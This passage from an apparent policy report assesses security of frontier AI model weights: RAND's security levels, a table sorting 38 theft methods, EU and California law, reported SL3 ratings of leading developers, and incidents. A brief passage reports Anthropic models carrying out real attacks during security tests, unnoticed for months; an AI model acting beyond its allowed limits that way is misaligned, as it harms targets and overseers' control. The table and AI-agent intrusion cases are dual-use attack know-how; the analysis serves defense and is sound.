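Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to screen such data reliably against a capable attacker. A developer could therefore follow the procedure exactly and still train on poisoned data. The staging area is still useful because it blocks known attacks and lets staff rescan old data when detection improves.

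Several other questions remain open:

- A private company may be unable to vet staff well enough to stop a state's agents, and may need help from the government. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois could also limit monitoring.
- Network links between distant sites may not be secure enough against a leading state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers. If they aren't, the draft's limits on training across several sites would have to stay, even though Microsoft has built dedicated fibre links for such training.
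- The developer's own security chief could certify its buildings, which may provide much less assurance than government accreditation.
- Shielded racks may not need the full 100 decibels.

The draft's ban on outside connections makes it difficult to serve models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for serving them. These would have strict divisions between parts of the system and use data diodes, which are hardware that lets information travel in only one direction. The design is for national security and other high-stakes uses, so it doesn't show how an ordinary commercial service could reach SL5.

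### Whether a high baseline is a good enough start

The Frontier Model Forum recommends ISO 27001, SOC 2, and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and guidance on secure software development. It says firms can use such existing standards to protect frontier AI, alongside practices tailored to it. The Forum based these recommendations on its members' publications and discussions with their security experts, so they reflect how those companies see their own needs.

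Extending established standards to AI infrastructure makes practical sense because auditors know how to assess them and suppliers already sell products that meet them. The basic measures also stop common attacks. For a developer that can't list its machines or revoke an exposed key, fixing those gaps is more urgent than shielding its racks.

Thiergart and colleagues say that most controls from existing high-security baselines are necessary for SL5. They disagree with a baseline-first approach mainly because of timing. A developer that finished the baseline before considering anything else might find in 2028 that its chips and buildings couldn't support stronger protection.

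Starting everything now is also risky, because a developer could spend heavily on shielding or separate sites and then find that the final standard required something else. It makes sense to begin with steps that keep options open, such as negotiating with chip makers and choosing sites where secure construction is possible. The most expensive construction can wait until more of the draft's questions have answers, unless the developer expects to need SL5 soon.

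RAND's SL3 controls avoid that dilemma. If they really take a year or less to put in place and adapt controls that many firms already use, a developer can implement them alongside its ordinary baseline.

### What the law requires

None of these documents binds a private developer by itself. NIST's security standards can be mandatory for federal systems, but other organisations use them voluntarily unless a contract or law requires them. RAND and the SL5 group have no regulatory authority. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends making AI data centres the 17th US critical infrastructure sector and establishing federal baselines for their cyber and physical security.

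California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. The law doesn't prescribe particular controls, so a developer can comply by publishing and following a modest plan.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that current frontier models exceed. It scheduled the European Commission's enforcement powers to begin in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

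The Act doesn't define "adequate", but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Developers that sign it must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to resist, including at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, and put measures in place to meet that goal. The minimum set of attackers is close to RAND's SL3.

Some of the Code's measures are already part of an ordinary baseline, such as regular patching, strong access control and security testing. Others address weights specifically. Signatories should keep a secure register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, which would fill a gap in inventories that list only machines. They should also encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, prevent copying to unmanaged devices and protect against insiders. Signatories may use different measures that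 achieve the same objectives.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 applies whether or not a developer signs. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other developers have to show by other means that their protection is adequate. This gives the Code considerably more weight than industry advice, although its controls are not binding. The Code doesn't require every signatory to plan for attacks by the most capable states, which leaves the hardest choice to the developer.

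## How much of the threat baseline measures stop

RAND's 2024 list of 38 ways to steal model weights provides a rough test of a security baseline. Scanning and patching directly address about six of them, and other ordinary measures, such as strong authentication and encryption, address about 15 more. A developer could meet its whole baseline and still have little defence against the other 17 or so.

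Most of the list is based on past attacks. RAND included a method if it found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for non-public cases. Even the armed break-in has a precedent. Robbers at a Chicago data facility incapacitated a guard and took servers, in the site's fourth break-in within two years.

### Sorting the 38 methods

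The left-hand column uses RAND's grouping of the methods by how they work. The sorting by type of control is this report's own. A method counts under "scanning and patching" if it uses a flaw that a public catalogue can list and a supplier can fix. It counts under "other ordinary controls" if a common baseline measure would usually stop or expose a competent criminal who tried it.

| RAND's category | Scanning and patching | Other ordinary controls | Neither |
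|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws that have a fix; reported flaws without a complete fix | An individual zero-day | Zero-days in large numbers |
| Using existing credentials | None | Social engineering; password guessing; exposed credentials; widening access already gained | None |
| Undermining access control | Bugs in the access-control software | None | Broken encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; another organisation's stolen keys |
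| Bypassing the main defences | None | Misconfiguration; less secure copies; weaker ways to log in | None |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software; prompts that make an application run code | Tampered machine-learning components | Extracting parameters through queries; distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | None | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | Crossing an air gap; reading signals that hardware leaks |
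| Physical access | Flaws in digital locks and cameras | Entry to server rooms; planted USB devices; tampering with devices elsewhere | Opening protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Suppliers | None | Third-party code; vendors with access to data | Compromised equipment and services |
| People | None | None | Bribery; extortion; planted job candidates; pressure through investors or partners; access that executives approve |
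| **Total** | **6** | **15** | **17** |

Several of these placements are debatable. Digital locks count under scanning and patching because RAND compares attacks on them to attacks on any other software. But scanners seldom reach building systems, and some flaws need hardware fixes. When researchers found a flaw in one company's hotel locks, every lock needed a new circuit board, and for months the company refused to pay for the boards. The placement of prompts that make an application run code is also debatable, since a developer's private application will never have a CVE record.

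Two other methods could be reclassified in the opposite direction. Third-party code includes accidental flaws that catalogues list and malicious packages that they list too late. Broken encryption also eventually leads to published fixes, but a state may have used the weakness for years by then. Scanning and patching act directly on four to eight of the 38 methods, depending on how these four cases are classified.

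The two entries for zero-days follow a distinction RAND makes. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence can stop an attacker with one or two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can use some of them to defeat the monitoring.

Bribery is in the last column even though ordinary baselines include background checks and access logs. An employee who already has access passes the check, and their activity looks like normal work in the logs. Recruiting an employee is also easier than most people imagine. RAND points out that recruiters can hide who they are and invent a cause that suits the target. For example, they might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that handing over a file will help slow it down.

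The totals aren't percentages of risk. RAND judged eight of the 38 attack routes likely to be infeasible for criminals and other non-state attackers but feasible for states. A baseline therefore protects better against criminals than 21 out of 38 suggests. It may protect less well against a state, because a patient attacker needs only one open route. RAND warns that heavy spending on one category doesn't make up for a gap in another.

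### How RAND estimated what attackers can do

RAND scored each method from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each of its five attacker classes. It asked experts for estimates, showed them the combined scores, and held workshops to discuss the results. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. The published scores are a rounded summary of opinion, which RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND set an opinion aside if existing evidence directly contradicted it.

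The scores stand for rough probabilities. For example, RAND (2024) writes in its announcement of the study that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance.

These figures assume the victim is an average technology company with SL1 defences, which are far weaker than a frontier developer's should be. They also count an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. An attacker who needs three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, completes all three only 51% of the time.

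Each score describes a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. A method that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Low scores for amateurs are therefore less reassuring for a company that thousands of amateurs would like to break into.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and less capable attackers. They disagreed much more about what states can do, particularly with leaked hardware signals and large stocks of zero-days. For AI-specific methods, including the one in RAND's example, most agreed that nobody could be very sure. The gap between 20% and 80% is best read as an informed guess that states are much better at this than amateurs, which few people would dispute.

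RAND gives reasons its scores may be too low, at least for states. States probably have methods that outside experts don't know about. They also reuse their tools, so an attack that would cost a newcomer $500,000 to develop may cost an intelligence agency very little to repeat.

### What AI has changed since 2024

RAND's scores describe feasibility in 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. AI has since become much better at finding flaws. A July working draft on AI security policy from Educated Guesswork (2026) concludes that models are very effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that attackers have the advantage for now.

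Some of the evidence comes from misuse that Anthropic detected among its own users. CyberScoop describes a workflow in which groups of AI agents examined the firmware of network appliances and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some of these may be false alarms or useless to an attacker. But if a quarter were real, the operation would find about 36 a year at that pace. Google's public tally, which RAND cites, recorded an average of 30 zero-days a year that attackers had used worldwide between 2014 and 2024, though it misses any that nobody detected.

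If results like these become common, having many zero-days rather than one will no longer distinguish intelligence agencies from criminals. RAND's estimate of under 20% for amateurs attacking machine-learning software is probably already too low. Its estimate for the most capable states can't rise much because it started above 80%. The biggest change is therefore probably among amateurs and criminals, the attackers that ordinary baselines are meant to stop.

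Defenders have the same tools as attackers and some advantages. A developer can give an AI model private source code that outside attackers don't have, and fixing a flaw removes it for every attacker. This could reduce the supply of zero-days in the long run. In the short run it produces many patches, so who gains depends partly on how fast defenders install them. Slow rollouts put training clusters at a disadvantage.

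AI also speeds up attacks that faster patching won't stop, such as those involving stolen access tokens. CyberScoop also reports that attackers linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. In another breach, they collected more than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 organisations' Microsoft cloud accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Ordinary defences are useful here, such as tokens that expire quickly and give access to very little, but staff who review alerts the next morning would be too late.

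These cases are unusual, because Anthropic (2026) says it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found for its September threat report. It also says none of the misuse, apart from one case of distillation, involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Attackers achieved these results with weaker models that Anthropic could monitor and cut off. Someone who stole the weights of a stronger model could use it for the same work without being monitored or cut off.

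### How secure the leading developers are

In early December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. The information came from two people familiar with the matter, according to a summary of the report by the Greek news outlet Protothema. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says Reuters couldn't independently verify it.

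Neither account identifies who carried out the assessments or describes what they tested. This matters because RAND wrote its levels as a guide, not a certification standard, so two competent assessors could reach different results. At SL3, a single number also covers protection against both outside criminals and insiders. RAND says the measures against these groups only partly overlap, so a developer could be strong against one and weak against the other.

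Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, is the only named outsider to rate it. She told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal (2026). She is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to the Chinese-language World Journal, and argues for more government involvement in the developers' security. Her judgement is independent of the companies, but readers can't check it without her evidence.

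Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. This admission is consistent with a rating slightly below SL3, which is supposed to cover insider threats.

A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses, so Anthropic's admission deserves some weight. Anthropic also said that no leading developer had reached the required level of security. That claim is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems and the claim makes its own position look better.

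Both companies replied to the December report. According to Protothema, Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in its reply, as Protothema paraphrases it.

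An earlier *Financial Times* report, summarised by the Ukrainian news site Babel, describes OpenAI's measures in more detail. OpenAI kept much of its proprietary technology on systems disconnected from the internet and other networks, and used fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms. To protect its weights, it blocked all internet connections that staff had not specifically approved. It also restricted who could learn about new algorithms. While OpenAI was developing o1, code-named Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared offices.

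These measures are serious, and some go beyond an ordinary baseline. But the account came from people at the company, and a list of measures doesn't show how well they would work against an attack.

In May 2024 RAND urged developers to prioritise several measures, including insider-threat programmes and interfaces that make weights hard to copy. It said that none was widely in place but that developers could complete them all within a year. If the December ratings are right, some of that work may still be unfinished more than two years later.

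An audit with a published scope would be much better evidence than anonymous sources or company statements. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has backed giving independent evaluators access to developers' internal systems to assess how well the safeguards work. Full results might have to stay confidential, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but an evaluator could publish the level reached and the kinds of attack it tried.

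### The record of thefts

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the closed weights of a frontier model. In the two leaks that RAND counts, of models from Meta and Mistral, the developer had given copies to outsiders, and someone passed one on.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the most relevant recent incident, drawing on the August risk report. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. They took no weights or customer data and did not breach the company's core networks.

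Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip in April 2026, but by then the route had been open for several weeks. The incident involved both a software flaw and people who already had some access, so a defence aimed at only one of these might have missed it.

In a letter, Rep. Casar's office criticises Anthropic for another slow discovery, this time of incidents in which its models carried out real attacks during security tests. Anthropic says the earliest happened in April 2026 and that nobody noticed it for about three months. It began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These incidents were not thefts, and Anthropic may monitor for stolen weights much better than it monitors tests. But a theft could also be harder to detect, because a careful thief would try to leave no evidence, while the evidence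 of these incidents was in Anthropic's own records.

RAND's interviews suggest that a lack of publicly known attacks is weak evidence that states aren't carrying them out. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most state-backed intrusions also go undiscovered for years. A state could use a stolen model privately without the victim ever learning of the theft.

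The lack of public reports that a state has stolen a model is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Suppose we estimate a 20% chance that a state has already stolen a particular model, and a 10% chance that such a theft would become public. Without any public report, the first estimate should fall only to about 18%. If the chance of a theft becoming public were 90%, the estimate should fall to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but the result depends mainly on how often such thefts become public, which is probably rare when a state is responsible.

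The record is more informative about criminals. A gang that stole weights for money would probably threaten to publish them or try to sell them, and either would be hard to keep quiet. The absence of any such case is modest evidence that criminals haven't succeeded, but it isn't evidence about whether a state has tried.

### Whether SL3 is enough for now

The main argument for stopping at SL3 is the burden of going further. Rosen says that would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access. She acknowledges that these steps would slow model improvement and have a real economic cost. RAND likewise says that SL4 requires significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. A developer that made these sacrifices when its rivals did not could fall behind them.

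RAND also generally advises organisations to make one level work before spending heavily on the next. OpenAI and Anthropic may not have finished SL3, and a working insider-threat programme would protect them better than half-built SL4 defences.

Stolen weights also lose value with time. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a rival could spend about $25 million to match a model that cost $200 million to train two years earlier. The methods behind these gains can leak too. Experts in the study judged it highly feasible for attackers of every class, including amateurs, to obtain them through human and organisational weaknesses. A developer that spent heavily on securing its weights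 could still lose much of its lead if attackers obtained its methods through its staff.

This argument is reasonable for commercial advantage but weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a state could do a great deal of harm in the months before its rivals caught up. A thief who kept access to the network could also take each new model as it appeared.

In December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. According to World Journal, the agency is concerned that an adversary who stole the discoveries or made them independently could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. Intelligence services may already be storing encrypted messages to read later. A state that stole a model capable of such discoveries could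 use it to look for more without outsiders knowing what it had found.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A legal requirement would partly address the worry about rivals, at least within one country, because every developer there would face the same costs. Rosen adds that developers need classified threat assessments and specialist help that only the government can provide.

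Stopping at SL3 is hard to defend for a developer whose models could give a hostile state a serious advantage, because SL3 isn't designed to resist a leading state's ordinary operations and AI is making attacks cheaper. But trying to reach SL4 everywhere at once would also be a mistake while SL3 is incomplete. RAND suggests finishing the lower levels while starting early on the measures that take longest.

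A developer can also begin with the models that need the most protection. A powerful model used only by the developer's own staff doesn't need a public endpoint, so the developer can isolate it without losing sales. Isolation would still slow research, but it would affect fewer people than if the same rules applied across the company.
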